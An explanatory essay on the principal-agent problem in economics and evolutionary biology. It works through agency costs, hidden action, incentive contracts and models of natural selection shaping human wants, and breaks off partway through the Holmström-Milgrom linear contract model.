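# Why agents act against their principals, and how the risk is managed

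## Why handing over a decision creates a risk

The principal–agent problem is the difficulty of getting one party, the agent, to act in the interest of another, the principal. The principal delegates by giving the agent the power to choose among actions that affect the principal. Shareholders delegate to managers, house sellers to estate agents, and voters to officials. Any of these agents can use that power for its own ends, and the principal then bears some or all of the resulting harm.

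Economists have studied the problem in earnest since the 1970s, mostly in companies and their employees. It also arises elsewhere, and some evolutionary writers see it even in the brain, which natural selection shaped but which can produce desires that do nothing for the genes behind it. The literature contains four broad ideas for managing the risk: shaping what the agent wants, paying it for results, keeping control over it, or choosing an agent who already shares the aim. All four depend on an explanation of where the risk comes from.

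### Why anyone delegates

The simplest reason to hand over a decision is a lack of time. A person who owns forty flats cannot answer every call about a boiler. Another is a lack of skill, since most people who need a tooth out are not dentists. The reason that causes the most trouble is a difference in information. In *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973), the economist Stephen Ross observed that, for some questions, an agency relationship exists because one side knows more about the state of the world than the other. He left this out of his own model to keep the mathematics manageable, but worried that he might be discarding something essential.

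Kenneth Arrow observed that a principal chooses an agent for their specialised knowledge, and so can never hope to check the agent's performance completely. A patient, for example, needs a surgeon's expertise and therefore can't fully judge the surgeon's work. Laffont and Martimort (2001) take Arrow's remark as a starting point in *The Theory of Incentives I*.

In large organisations, people also hand over decisions because those with savings to risk are often not those who are good at running a business. Fama and Jensen (1983) argue that organisations which separate the two roles survive partly because each side can specialise, and partly because they have found ways to contain the trouble the separation causes.

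### Two conditions for a loss

According to Laffont and Martimort, delegation does damage only when the agent's objectives conflict with the principal's and the agent also has information that the principal lacks.

When the agent has no private information, a contract can solve the problem of conflicting goals. If the principal sees everything the agent does and a court will enforce their agreement, the principal can specify the conduct it wants and refuse to pay for anything else, even though the agent may still dislike the work. When the two share the same goals, the agent uses its private knowledge as the principal would want. Economists studied this case early, in the theory of teams, where all members have the same goal but each knows something different. Teams can still fail because messages get lost or arrive late, but their members don't need incentives.

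The missing information comes in two main forms. Hidden action, also called moral hazard, is conduct that the principal cannot observe, such as how hard the agent worked or how carefully it drove. Hidden information is a fact that the agent knows and the principal does not. Suppose a buyer wants ten units of some good from a contractor whose cost is either 5 or 8 a unit, and only the contractor knows which. A buyer who knew the cost would pay a total of 50 or 80. One who does not know it, and who wants all ten units either way, has to offer 80, so a low-cost contractor makes a profit of 30. Laffont and Martimort show that the buyer can reduce this profit by ordering less from contractors who claim a high cost. Some trades that would have benefited both sides then never happen.

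Delegation can also be risky when the principal can see what the agent is doing, because a contract only helps if a third party can enforce it. A film producer may know that the director has lost interest, and the director may know that the producer knows, but no judge could establish it from the footage. Laffont and Martimort call such facts nonverifiable.

### A project with hidden work

A numerical example, based on Laffont and Martimort's model of hidden action, illustrates this. A principal owns a project but cannot run it alone. The project yields 200 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.4 if the agent does not. The agent dislikes the effort of working as much as losing 20. The agent has no wealth and no better option elsewhere, and both parties care only about average amounts.

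Suppose first that the principal can see whether the agent works. The principal offers 20 on condition that the agent works. The agent accepts, since 20 just covers the effort, and the principal keeps 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140. This is the first best, the outcome the parties would reach if the principal could see and enforce everything relevant.

If the principal cannot see whether the agent works, a flat payment of 20 gets nothing done, because the agent receives it either way. The principal can only pay according to the result, so it offers a bonus *b* for success and nothing for failure. An agent who works expects 0.8*b* − 20, and one who does not expects 0.4*b*. Working is at least as good for the agent when 0.8*b* − 20 ≥ 0.4*b*, so the bonus must be at least 50. At that bonus the agent's expected pay is 0.8 × 50 = 40. Of this, 20 compensates the agent for its effort. The other 20 is an agency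 rent, which is what the agent earns above its next best option because the principal cannot fully observe its work. The principal keeps 120.

So far, hiding the work has only moved 20 from the principal to the agent, and the project still runs at full effort. With a smaller project, the result is worse because the agent doesn't work at all. Suppose success yields 90. Work raises the expected yield from 36 to 72, a gain of 36 for an effort of 20, so the two parties together would gain 16. But the principal would still have to offer a bonus of 50, or 40 in expected pay, which would leave it with 32. It does better to pay nothing and let the agent idle, which leaves it with 36.

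| What the principal keeps | Agent works, work visible | Agent works, work hidden | Agent does not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success yields 200 | 140 | 120 | 80 |
| Success yields 90 | 52 | 32 | 36 |

The principal sensibly chooses not to pay the agent to work, so the agent doesn't, and neither of them gets the 16. With these probabilities, the same happens to every project whose success is worth between 50 and 100. Below 50, the effort is not worth making, and above 100, the principal gains enough from it to pay the rent.

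In general, if the agent succeeds with probability *p*₁ when working and *p*₀ when idle, and working costs the agent *c*, the smallest bonus that induces work is *c*/(*p*₁ − *p*₀) and the rent is *p*₀*c*/(*p*₁ − *p*₀). Rewarding an outcome that depends heavily on luck is therefore expensive. If the idle agent succeeded with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, the bonus would have to be 100 and the rent would be 60. Inducing work would then no longer be worthwhile even for the project worth 200, because the principal would keep 80 with the bonus and 120 without it.

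The agent's rent in the example depends on the assumption that it has no wealth. Under what economists call limited liability, the principal cannot make the agent pay more than it has. If the agent has savings of 20, the principal can offer 30 for success and demand 20 for failure. The gap between the two outcomes is still 50, so the agent still works, but its expected pay is now 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 20 = 20, which just covers the cost of its effort. The rent disappears, and the principal again expects 140, although it observes no more than before. With savings of 10, the rent falls by half. An agent with enough wealth could buy the project for 140 and keep whatever it yields.

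Laffont and Martimort state that hidden action is no problem when the agent is indifferent to risk and can cover the losses. An agent who dislikes risk would want extra pay for the chance of losing 20. In this model, differing interests and hidden conduct are therefore necessary for a loss, but not sufficient. The agent must also be unable to bear the bad outcomes itself, or unwilling to do so at a reasonable price. This condition usually holds, since few employees could pay for a failed product launch.

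A principal's loss can be measured against the first best or against having no agent. The principal with the larger project is 20 worse off than in the first best, but 120 better off than it would be without an agent. Most complaints about agents are based on the first comparison, but most decisions about whether to hire one should be based on the second.

### From Adam Smith to Ross

This concern is much older than the mathematical models of it. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that the directors of joint-stock companies, being "the managers rather of other people's money than of their own", could not be expected to watch over it as partners watch over theirs. He compared them to a rich man's stewards, who consider small savings beneath their master's dignity, and concluded that "negligence and profusion" must always prevail, more or less, in such companies.

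In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means gave the point its modern form in a study of large American corporations, where ownership had separated from control. Shares were scattered over many holders, so managers ran firms that belonged to other people. *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition* (Gindis, 2020) says Berle and Means assumed that managers' discretion would remain unchecked. Later writers disputed that assumption more than the claim that ownership and control had separated.

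Ross turned the matter into an optimisation problem. He defines an agency relationship broadly, as one in which one party acts for another, or represents it, in some domain of decisions. In his model, the agent picks an act, and the payoff depends on that act and on chance. The two have agreed a fee that depends on the payoff, which the principal chooses knowing that the agent will pick the act that is best for itself under that fee. Ross considers why a principal who can foresee the agent's choice would not just order the right act. He answers that the principal would have to monitor whether the agent obeyed, which might be possible in principle but cost more than it was worth.

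Ross found that, for an interesting class of preferences and a broad class of payoffs, the need to motivate the agent does not prevent an efficient arrangement. This favorable result depends partly on the kind of conflict he studied. As Harris and Raviv (1979) point out, the parties in Ross's model diverge only because they have different attitudes to risk, and a well-chosen fee can sometimes align those attitudes. In Harris and Raviv's own model, the agent would rather work less, and the principal minds only if its share of the payoff falls. The agent in the project example also prefers to work less.

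### Jensen and Meckling on the cost of agency

Jensen and Meckling (1976) published *Theory of the Firm*, the paper that most later work cites, three years after Ross. They took Smith's remark on directors as their epigraph and asked what the problem costs and who pays. Gindis reports that a colleague at Rochester asked what was new, since accountants had discussed stewardship for decades, and that the first journal they submitted the paper to rejected it. In 2025, Stulz described it in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* as the most highly cited paper in financial economics.

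Jensen and Meckling define an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more persons engage another "to perform some service on their behalf which involves delegating some decision making authority". This is narrower than Ross's definition because it requires a contract. They say that if both sides maximise their own utility (a numerical description of what an individual wants), there is good reason to expect that the agent will not always act in the principal's best interest. They divide the cost of the relationship into three parts.

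- Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on limiting the agent's deviations. The term covers more than watching, and takes in budget limits, pay policies and operating rules.
- Bonding costs are what the agent spends on guaranteeing that it will not harm the principal, or that it will compensate the principal if it does.
- The residual loss is the money value of the harm to the principal from the divergence that remains once both sides have done all the monitoring and bonding worth doing.

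Agency cost is the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on assuring the principal of good conduct (bonding), and the loss from whatever divergence remains between the agent's decisions and the principal's interests. Gindis regards the inclusion of bonding as the advance on earlier treatments such as Ross's, which had looked only at the principal's side. The definition also implies that some divergence is worth tolerating, since a principal who spends 100 to prevent a loss of 60 is 40 worse off.

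Their main case is an owner-manager who sells shares. While he owns the whole firm, each dollar it spends on thick carpets costs him a dollar. Once he has sold 5 percent, it costs him 95 cents, so he buys carpets until the last dollar's worth gives him only as much satisfaction as 95 cents of his own money spent elsewhere. Selling more shares reduces his part of the cost further.

Jensen and Meckling prove that when an owner-manager sells shares in his firm, the new shareholders do not pay for his extra perquisites, provided they foresee them when they buy. In an invented example, a firm would be worth 1,000 if its owner-manager took no perquisites, and he values perquisites that cost *F* at 20√*F*. As sole owner, he takes perquisites until the last unit is worth exactly what it costs, at *F* = 100. The firm is then worth 900 and the perquisites are worth 200 to him, for a total of 1,100.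 He then sells half the shares and stays on as manager. Each unit of perquisites now costs him only half as much, so he increases *F* to 400, and the value of the firm drops to 600.

If buyers expected the owner to run the firm as before, they would pay 450 for a half that would turn out to be worth 300. He would come out ahead, with 450 in cash, 300 in shares and 400 in perquisites, a total of 1,150. Buyers who foresee how he will behave pay only 300. He then has 300 in cash, 300 in shares and the same 400 in perquisites, a total of 1,000, which is 100 less than before the sale. He bears the whole 300 fall in the firm's value, and the extra perquisites make up only 200 of it. He would sell on these terms only if he had a use for the cash that was worth the loss of 100, such as spreading his risks or financing a venture too big to fund alone.

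This owner would pay up to 100 in bonding costs for a device that credibly held his perquisites at the old level, because buyers would then pay more for the shares. Jensen and Meckling use this reasoning to explain why managers hire independent auditors to vouch for their accounts, and why firms that borrow sometimes propose restrictions on themselves. They also argue that a manager who fails to maximise the firm's value may still be acting consistently with efficiency, since the only fair comparison is with arrangements that people could actually set up, once their costs are counted.

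The proof depends on buyers estimating the manager's conduct correctly on average, and doing so before they pay. They don't need to know this particular manager's intentions. If the principals cannot price the agent's conduct in advance, or if the agent's opportunities grow after the deal, the principals bear part of the loss.

### Unhelpful conduct and harmful conduct

Jensen and Meckling give several examples of perquisites, including office furnishings, purchases from friends, and "a larger than optimal computer to play with". But they think the most important conflict is probably that a manager with a shrinking stake loses the incentive to look for profitable new ventures, or avoids them because learning a new technology is too much trouble.

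An agent that slacks in this way, or follows its own taste where the principal's would have been different, is unhelpful because it delivers less than it could have. The idle agent in the project example still leaves the principal with 80 that it would not otherwise have had, and the most the principal can lose through idleness is the value of the missing help. The oversized computer is a borderline case, since the shareholders paid for it.

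Harmful conduct takes or endangers what the principal already had. Theft is the simplest kind. Jensen and Meckling exclude it from their model in a footnote, noting that if a manager could steal freely, the rate at which he could turn the firm's wealth into his own would depend on the fence's commission. Entrenchment is slower. Managers who are no longer any good make themselves hard to remove, and the board fails to act. According to Stulz, Jensen later connected this to firms with a large, steady income, which can waste money for years without failing. Jensen's example was the oil companies that destroyed shareholders' wealth by spending the proceeds of high oil prices on unrelated acquisitions.

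Reckless risk-taking is harder to recognise because it can look like initiative. Suppose a firm's owner makes decisions on behalf of its lenders, who are the principals. He has borrowed 100, must repay 100, and has nothing else to lose. A safe project returns 120 for certain, leaving him 20 after he repays the lenders. A gamble returns 200 half the time and nothing the other half. Its average return is only 100, but the owner prefers it because he keeps 100 half the time, an average of 50 instead of 20. The lenders' expected repayment falls from 100 to 50.

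The owner's limited liability in this case gives him the gains and leaves the lenders with the losses. He is not lazy, and the lenders would have done better if he were. The success bonus that got the agent in the project example to work is one-sided in the same way, since it pays 50 for a good result and deducts nothing for a bad one.

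## Shaping what the agent wants: genes and brains

An employer can pay, watch or replace a manager, but has little say over what he enjoys. Natural selection, by contrast, gradually changes what animals find pleasant, frightening or worth an effort, and each animal then acts on those wants without further guidance. Shaping the agent's wants seems like the most complete of the four ideas for managing delegation, since an agent who wants the right things needs neither a bonus nor a supervisor. Economists who study the evolution of preferences have used models to work out when this succeeds and how a useful want can become a liability.

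### Why genes leave decisions to brains

Genes change over generations, while food, mates and dangers change by the hour. Richard Dawkins built his account of behaviour in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) on this difference in speed. Genes act by controlling which proteins a body makes. This is a powerful way to build an animal, but it takes months, so it cannot help the animal escape a predator that is already chasing it. Bibliomania's study guide to the book quotes Dawkins's summary: "Genes are the primary policy-makers; brains are the executives". He compares genes to the programmer of a chess computer, who can supply knowledge and general hints beforehand but cannot step in once the game has begun.

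The delay explains why animals need quick reactions, but a long list of reflexes would also be quick. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argues that wants evolved because animals meet situations too numerous and too new for any such list. A list of correct choices between any two of 100 foods would need 4,950 entries, one for each pair. An animal that attaches a value to each food needs only 100 values and the ability to tell which of two is higher. A list also could not cover a berry patch that none of the animal's ancestors ever saw.

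Animals can be good at learning things a list would leave out. Robson cites a 1978 experiment by Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor, in which great tits chose between two sources of food with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early on to find out which source was better, and came within 5 percent of the highest payoff theoretically possible.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, model this division of labour using an animal that decides which foods to look for and where. If the chance of finding each food in each place had stayed the same for long enough, selection could have fixed the whole routine and left the animal nothing to decide. If the chances change too quickly for that but the animal can observe them, it is best for the animal to inherit tastes that match what each food contributes to reproduction and work out for itself where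 the food is.

This still doesn't explain why an animal should have a taste for food. Food matters to selection only because it helps to produce descendants. An animal could in principle want only fitness, meaning expected success in leaving descendants, adjusted for their quality, and eat only as a means to that end. Robson's answer is that no individual has enough offspring to learn from them what increases fitness.

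In an example from Robson and Robalino, option A produces one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3. Option B has these probabilities the other way round, so A averages 5/3 offspring and B averages 4/3. An individual who tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more, and tosses a coin after a tie will commit to B a third of the time, and so will average 14/9 offspring after the trial. Individuals who inherit a preference for A average 5/3, because the preference reflects the results of a great many ancestors' lives instead of two trials. The gap is about 7 percent per generation, which is enough for the ratio of inheritors to experimenters to quadruple in about 20 generations.

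A proximate goal is something that an individual wants for its own sake and that served fitness in the past. Food and sex are the standard examples. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, mention lists that also include prestige, a comfortable temperature and a good view.

### Selection as a principal

In the first volume of *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994), the game theorist Ken Binmore described selection as a principal whose agent is the set of mental mechanisms that produce an individual's choices. His principal can pursue its goal only through agents it controls indirectly, so it looks for the incentive scheme that least distorts the result. Robson adds that this principal has remarkable control, since it can either prescribe actions directly or determine what the agent likes and let the agent choose.

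Calling natural selection a "principal" is only a way of describing its results, since selection has no intentions. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, explain how those results arise. Individuals inherit their utility functions, and the functions that lead to more descendants spread. If mutation supplies enough variety, the population ends up close to the utility function a deliberate designer would have chosen to maximise fitness. This assumes that the success of one type does not depend on how common the others are. Whether genes can count as a principal in any stronger sense is a separate dispute.

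Rayo and Robson try to explain why the agent ends up wanting other things besides the principal's objective, even though a principal with so much control could seemingly give it that objective alone.

### What Nature knows and what the individual knows

Their model has two players, Nature and the individual. The individual takes an action *x*, such as how much to eat. The individual's fitness *y* depends on this action and on a state of the world, *σ*, that neither player fully knows. Nature has one clue, *s*, to the state, which stands for whatever stayed constant over evolutionary time. Rayo and Robson's examples are that fatty food is a vital source of energy and that ultraviolet light helps the body make vitamin D. The individual has another clue, *t*, which stands for local facts such as where the prey is and how strong it looks.

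Nature observes one clue, *s*, and gives the individual a utility function. The individual observes another clue, *t*, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The state then determines how much fitness that action produces. The problem is to find a utility function that always leads the individual to the action that would be best for someone who had both clues. The solution depends on what the individual knows and on how finely its wants can adjust to circumstances.

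| Best utility function | Wants can vary with the local clue *t* | Wants cannot vary with *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Individual knows Nature's clue *s* | Fitness alone, or a fixed response to each *t* | Fitness alone |
| Individual does not know *s* | A fixed response to each *t* | Fitness plus a term that rewards particular actions |

If people knew everything that Nature knows, Nature could make fitness their only goal, and they would work out the rest. But people start life ignorant of much that matters. For example, a woman can't directly tell whether her immune system is compatible with a possible partner's, which affects the fitness of their children. According to research that Rayo and Robson cite, partners with compatible immune systems smell good to her, so the smell guides her choice in place of that knowledge.

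If wants could vary with every local fact, Nature could reward only the right action in each situation, and the individual would be an automaton. Some wants do vary this way, such as wanting a cold drink when too hot and a hot drink when too cold. But Rayo and Robson doubt that an animal with an immense list of such responses could compete with one that draws its own inferences, though they admit this argument is speculative.

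They think human evolution comes closest to the remaining case, in which the individual does not know *s* and its wants do not vary with *t*. Their main theorem says that Nature can still obtain the best action every time, with the utility function

*U* = *y* + *α*(*x*, *s*).

The individual wants fitness, and it also likes or dislikes certain actions regardless of their consequences. The added term *α* represents these likes and dislikes, and depends only on the action and on Nature's clue.

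To see how the term works, take a meal of a certain size. Given Nature's clue, some local clue *t*(*x*) would make exactly that meal the right one. An individual who saw this local clue, did not know Nature's, and cared only about fitness would misjudge the meal. It might expect a slightly larger one to raise its fitness when in truth the best point had already come. The added term cancels the mistake. Its slope at each action is equal and opposite to the gain that the individual wrongly expects there, or in symbols

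*α*′(*x*) = −E[∂*y*/∂*x* | *t*(*x*)].

The proof assumes that each action has diminishing returns, that a higher value of either clue makes a higher state more likely, and that a higher state makes more of the action worthwhile. If the individual chooses several actions at once, it also assumes that more of one does not reduce the return to another. Under these conditions, a utility function that consists of fitness alone almost never produces the best action. It could do so for at most one value of Nature's clue.

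### How a helpful want does harm

In Rayo and Robson's simplest example, fitness is *y* = −(*x* − *σ*)². The individual does best when its action matches the state, and it loses the square of any miss. Each clue equals the state plus an independent random error. *L* is the relative precision of Nature's clue, that is, its precision as a share of the two clues' combined precision, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. Someone with both clues would choose *Ls* + (1 − *L*)*t*, and the utility function that leads the individual there is

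*U* = *y* − [*L*/(1 − *L*)](*x* − *s*)².

Suppose *L* is 0.75, so that Nature's clue is three times as precise as the individual's and the weight *L*/(1 − *L*) is 3. Nature's clue is 10 and the individual's is 6. An individual who cared only about fitness would choose 6, its best guess at the state. With the added term, it maximises −(*x* − 6)² − 3(*x* − 10)², leaving out a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(*x* − 6) + 6(*x* − 10) = 0, so *x* = 9. This equals 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6, which someone with both clues would choose. The individual never learns that Nature's clue is 10, but it finds actions more unpleasant the further they are from 10 and weighs this against its own estimate.

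If the true state is 6, the local clue was exactly right. By choosing 9, the individual loses (9 − 6)² = 9 units of fitness, whereas one who cared only about fitness would have lost nothing.

| Action | Fitness if the state is 9 | Fitness if the state is 6 | Added term | Utility if the state is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −9 | 0 | −48 | −48 |
| 9 | 0 | −9 | −3 | −12 |
| 10 | −1 | −16 | 0 | −16 |

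The term that helped can also do harm, because it moves the choice from 6 to 9. The individual gains 9 units from this change if the state is 9 and loses 9 units if the state is 6. It has made no mistake by its own standards, and ignorance no longer drives its choice. Even if it knew for certain that the state was 6, it would still choose 9, because that gives it a utility of −12 instead of −48.

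The want can still be worth having on average even if it leads to a bad outcome once. Suppose the errors in Nature's clue have a variance of 4 and those in the individual's clue have a variance of 12, which again makes *L* 0.75. As long as Nature's clue is right on average, an individual with the added term loses 3 units on average, compared with 12 for one that relies only on its own clue.

Now suppose the environment changes but the inherited target stays at 10. If the state is now 6, as in the example, the individual with the added term loses 9.75 on average, which is still better than the 12 it would lose without the term. The term makes it worse off only when the target misses the state by more than about 4.5. If the target misses by 8, the individual loses about 37. This is a mismatch, meaning that wants that once served fitness no longer do so because the environment has changed. Rayo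 and Robson say that their mechanism would have produced the best choices in hunter-gatherer societies but may not do so in modern conditions, and they single out contraception.

Inherited wants can also become outdated even if the state doesn't change. If an individual's own clue became perfectly accurate, the individual would do best to ignore Nature's clue, but its inherited wants would still lead it to give that clue the old weight. It would lose 2.25 units on average, while an individual that cared only about fitness would lose none.

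### How strong the built-in wants should be

In the worked case, raising the local clue by 1 moves the individual's choice by 0.25, while it would move the choice of someone who cared only about fitness by 1. Rayo and Robson treat this ratio, 1 − *L*, as a measure of the individual's autonomy. The less Nature's clue is worth compared with the individual's, the more autonomy the individual should have.

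Rayo and Robson give the example of a hike across Baffin Island. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because there are so many to cross. There have rarely been good reasons to walk up to a large carnivore, so Nature's information is precise and the fear leaves hikers little discretion. Rivers can be useful, and whether to cross one depends on the river, so more is left to the hiker's judgment. Rayo and Robson offer this as an anecdote, and it is weak evidence for the model because anyone could fit a different set of fears to it by guessing differently about how precise Nature's information was.

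Experiments on monkeys provide better support. Rayo and Robson extend the model to two individuals who act in turn. The second sees what the first did but not the clue behind it, and should therefore have a built-in liking for copying the first. With variances of 4 and 12, the second should give a weight of 0.8 to the first individual's action and 0.2 to its own clue. If Nature's clue were worthless, the two weights would be equal, so imitation should be strongest where Nature's information is most precise.

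Monkeys have no inborn fear of snakes, but Cook and Mineka found in 1989 that they readily learn to fear them by watching another monkey act afraid of one. Teaching them to fear flowers this way is much harder. The model predicts this difference if ancestral experience is more informative about snakes than about flowers, which is plausible but still an assumption.

Built-in wants can also affect how hard a task feels. In another of Rayo and Robson's examples, fitness is what the individual gains from its effort minus the burden of that effort. With *L* at 0.75, the best utility function makes the burden feel four times as large as it is and adds a direct pleasure in the work. Both adjustments vary with *L*, so two tasks with the same real burden can feel quite different. Rayo and Robson suggest this is why a 10-kilometre walk feels easier with a magnificent view than on the way to work.

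### How this differs from a contract

Unlike the project owner in section 1, Nature pays no wage, because it determines what the individual enjoys, and in the model this enjoyment does not use up any fitness. There is no agency rent, and the individual cannot turn the job down.

Rayo and Robson note that their problem would look trivial to a contract theorist, because Nature can attach a reward to any action. The difficulty is that Nature, unlike an employer, cannot pass on the information it has, even though the individual would have every reason to use it.

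Rayo and Robson's individual meets both of Laffont and Martimort's conditions for a loss, since it has private information and wants things other than fitness. Yet Nature loses nothing by delegating while the environment is stable, because the extra wants make up for what the individual doesn't know. With the variances used above, an agent who shared Nature's objective exactly would lose four times as much fitness. An agent who lacks the principal's knowledge may therefore serve it better with a different aim. The danger is that the agent will keep that aim after the conditions that made it useful have changed.

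### Temptation and stubborn fears

The individual in Rayo and Robson's model reasons perfectly from the clue it has. Other models assume a less capable brain, and the wants that evolve in those models have drawbacks even in the environment where they evolved.

In *Information, evolution and utility* (2006), Samuelson and Swinkels consider an individual who can take an option, such as eating, or pass it up. Each choice gives the individual some chance of surviving long enough to reproduce. The individual receives a signal about each chance but must turn every signal into a belief by the same rule, however reliable the signal is. Samuelson and Swinkels defend this restriction by arguing that knowledge is hard to inherit. Mutation can make carrots taste a little better much more easily than it can give a brain the facts about vitamin A.

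They show that an individual who interprets its signals correctly should care only about success, while one who doesn't will usually gain from also liking or disliking the act itself. In one of their examples, passing up the food always gives a 1/3 chance of success, but the individual's signal about this is pure noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance of success from eating is spread over the same range, and the individual sees it accurately. With no taste for food, the individual succeeds 50 percent of the time. The best added liking for eating, worth a third as much as success, raises the rate to about 52.5 percent. Someone who knew both chances would succeed about 55.6 percent of the time, so the taste recovers less than half of the success lost to bad information.

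How much liking to add depends on the errors the individual makes when it is nearly indifferent, since only then can a small push change what it does. A valuable activity may need no liking at all. Samuelson and Swinkels remark that people who enjoy sex, and know that courtship leads to it, don't also need to enjoy courtship.

The same reasoning explains temptation. Someone deciding whether to go hunting may know a good deal about the risks of the trip, but someone deciding whether to eat a steak they already have knows much less about whether next year will bring a famine. A liking for steak strong enough to make people eat it in that situation would also send them on hunts that are too dangerous. Combining a moderate pleasure in eating steak with displeasure at leaving one uneaten works better, because the displeasure arises only when the steak is within reach.

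In another numerical example, the pleasure is worth 1/8 as much as success and the displeasure is worth 1/4 as much. The total push towards eating is then 3/8 when the food is at hand and 1/8 when the individual would have to fetch it.

This arrangement causes the individual discomfort. People who are sure they can resist a bowl of cashews may still want someone to put it back in the pantry, because looking at the cashews without eating any is the worst outcome. Samuelson and Swinkels insist that this inner conflict is neither an evolutionary error nor simply a product of mismatch. However, their model doesn't predict which temptations people will feel. In one example they give, the built-in push is stronger where the individual is better informed, so the pattern depends on what information our ancestors had, which is hard to recover.

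They also use the model to explain why many people fear snakes but few fear mushrooms. Suppose each trip through a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and otherwise gives no sign of danger. A poisonous mushroom kills 2 times in 1,000 and makes the eater ill the rest of the time. The mushroom is deadlier, but people who wrongly think it is safe almost always survive, learn from the illness and stop eating it. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe gets no such warning and keeps going back, with a 63 percent chance of dying within 1,000 trips. A fear of snakes that persists even when someone says the swamp is safe can therefore raise fitness, although the reassurance will sometimes be true.

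Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that a rational person should treat a strong want as evidence and weigh it against everything else they know. Some foods that pregnant women come to dislike contain toxins that can cross the placenta, so the dislike was worth heeding long before anyone knew the reason. But the urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter reflects a risk of famine that most of the paper's readers no longer face. Treating wants as evidence would let people discount outdated ones, but Samuelson and Swinkels doubt that our ancestors reasoned this way.

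### Expecting more than one gets

People considering a move to California expect to be much happier there, mainly because of the weather. In 1998 Schkade and Kahneman reported that Californians are no happier than people elsewhere. Psychologists distinguish decision utility, which drives a choice, from experienced utility, the satisfaction that follows. Robson and Samuelson argue that natural selection would make the two differ.

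Their argument rests on two limits of the brain. Pleasure has a maximum and a minimum, and people cannot reliably choose between options whose expected pleasures are very close. The best use of this limited range is to make satisfaction change steeply around the likely results and hardly at all elsewhere. But the likely results change over a person's life. After a success, the steep part has to move up, or the next set of choices will all feel equally good.

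Suppose someone makes two choices in turn, each yielding 10 units of fitness on average, plus or minus some luck. The first result doesn't affect the second. In the simplest version of Robson and Samuelson's model, the person starts out expecting full satisfaction from any total above 20 and none from a total below it. Once the first result is in, the threshold moves to that result plus 10. At the start, the person expects to be satisfied with a total of 23, but if the first choice yields 15 and the second yields 8, the threshold has moved to 25 and they are dissatisfied. They expect no satisfaction from a total of 18, but if the choices yield 6 and then 12, the threshold has moved to 16 and they are satisfied.

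On average, people in this model who expect great satisfaction get less than they expected, and people who expect misery are less miserable than they expected. The person must not foresee this adjustment, because foreseeing it would distort the first choice. As the errors in comparing pleasures become very small, the person's choices approach the ones that are best for fitness, so the principal loses almost nothing by delegating, even though the person's expectations remain false.

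### Weighing bad outcomes more heavily

Another problem arises because descendants multiply. Suppose one strategy yields two offspring per individual every generation, and another yields three in good years and one in bad years, with everyone who follows it having the same luck. Good and bad years are equally common, so both average two. But after one good year and one bad year, the steady strategy has multiplied its numbers by 4 and the variable one by only 3. A single year without offspring would end the line, whatever happened in the other years.

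An individual who judges strategies by their average number of offspring will overrate the variable strategy. Pessimism, or acting as though bad outcomes were more likely than they are, can correct this. The variable strategy's long-run growth is about 1.73 per generation, and the individual would value it at that figure if it gave the bad year a weight of about 63 percent instead of 50.

The correction makes sense only for risks that everyone of a type shares. When individuals face independent risks, good and bad results average out within each generation. Robson and Robalino show that selection then favours individuals who are indifferent to risk in the number of their offspring. They also review experiments by Oprea and Robalino (2024), in which people responded differently to shared and independent risks, even though they shared the outcomes only with the other participants present.

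## Paying the agent for results

Contract theorists take the agent's wants as fixed and look for terms that make serving the principal the best choice for an agent who cares only about its own ends. The success bonus in section 1 did this, but the principal had to pay the agent a rent because the agent could not pay for a failure. Much of the theory concerns an agent who could pay for a failure but dislikes risk. That dislike is usually enough to keep the two parties from reaching the first best.

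### Two constraints on every contract

Bengt Holmström's Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes the principal's task as finding the most profitable contract that meets two constraints.

- The participation constraint requires that the agent expect at least as much from the contract as from its next best option. Otherwise it will turn the contract down.
- The incentive constraint requires that the agent prefer the action the principal intends to every other action open to it. Otherwise it will sign and then do something else.

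Let *u*(*s*) be the agent's utility from pay *s*, *C*(*e*) the cost to it of effort *e*, and *U* the value of its next best option. Averaging over everything luck might do at each level of effort, the constraints are

E[*u*(*s*) | *e*] − *C*(*e*) ≥ *U*

E[*u*(*s*) | *e*] − *C*(*e*) ≥ E[*u*(*s*) | *e*′] − *C*(*e*′) for every other effort *e*′.

In the project example, a flat payment of 20 met the participation constraint but not the incentive constraint.

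Because of the participation constraint, the principal pays for any burden the contract puts on the agent. If the job is hard or the pay depends on luck, the principal has to offer more to get anyone to sign.

The principal can sometimes meet both constraints and still reach the first best. This happens if the result doesn't depend on luck or if the agent doesn't mind risk. It can also happen if some results are possible only when the agent has shirked. Suppose output equals effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1, and the principal wants an effort of 5. Any output below 5 then proves that the agent shirked, so the principal can pay a flat wage for an output of 5 or more and set a heavy penalty for anything less. An agent who works as agreed never risks the penalty.

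In most jobs, a bad result doesn't prove that the agent shirked, since a hard-working salesperson can have a terrible month. In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), Holmström proved that when no result is conclusive and the agent dislikes both risk and effort, even the best available contract always falls short of what the parties could achieve if the principal could observe the agent's effort. The proof relies on some technical assumptions, including limits on the size of rewards and penalties.

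### How large a share to pay

Holmström and the economist Paul Milgrom developed a simple model to measure this loss. Output is the agent's effort *e* plus noise, a normally distributed random amount with an average of zero and variance *v*. The principal sees only the output and pays the agent a fixed sum *A* plus a share *B* of it. Effort costs the agent *c*·*e*²/2, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.

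The principal is indifferent to risk. The agent values uncertain pay at its average minus *r*/2 times its variance, where *r* measures how much the agent dislikes risk. Since the agent receives a share *B* of the noise, its pay has variance *B*²*v*, and the contract is worth

*A* + *B*·*e* − *c*·*e*²/2 − *r*·*B*²·*v*/2

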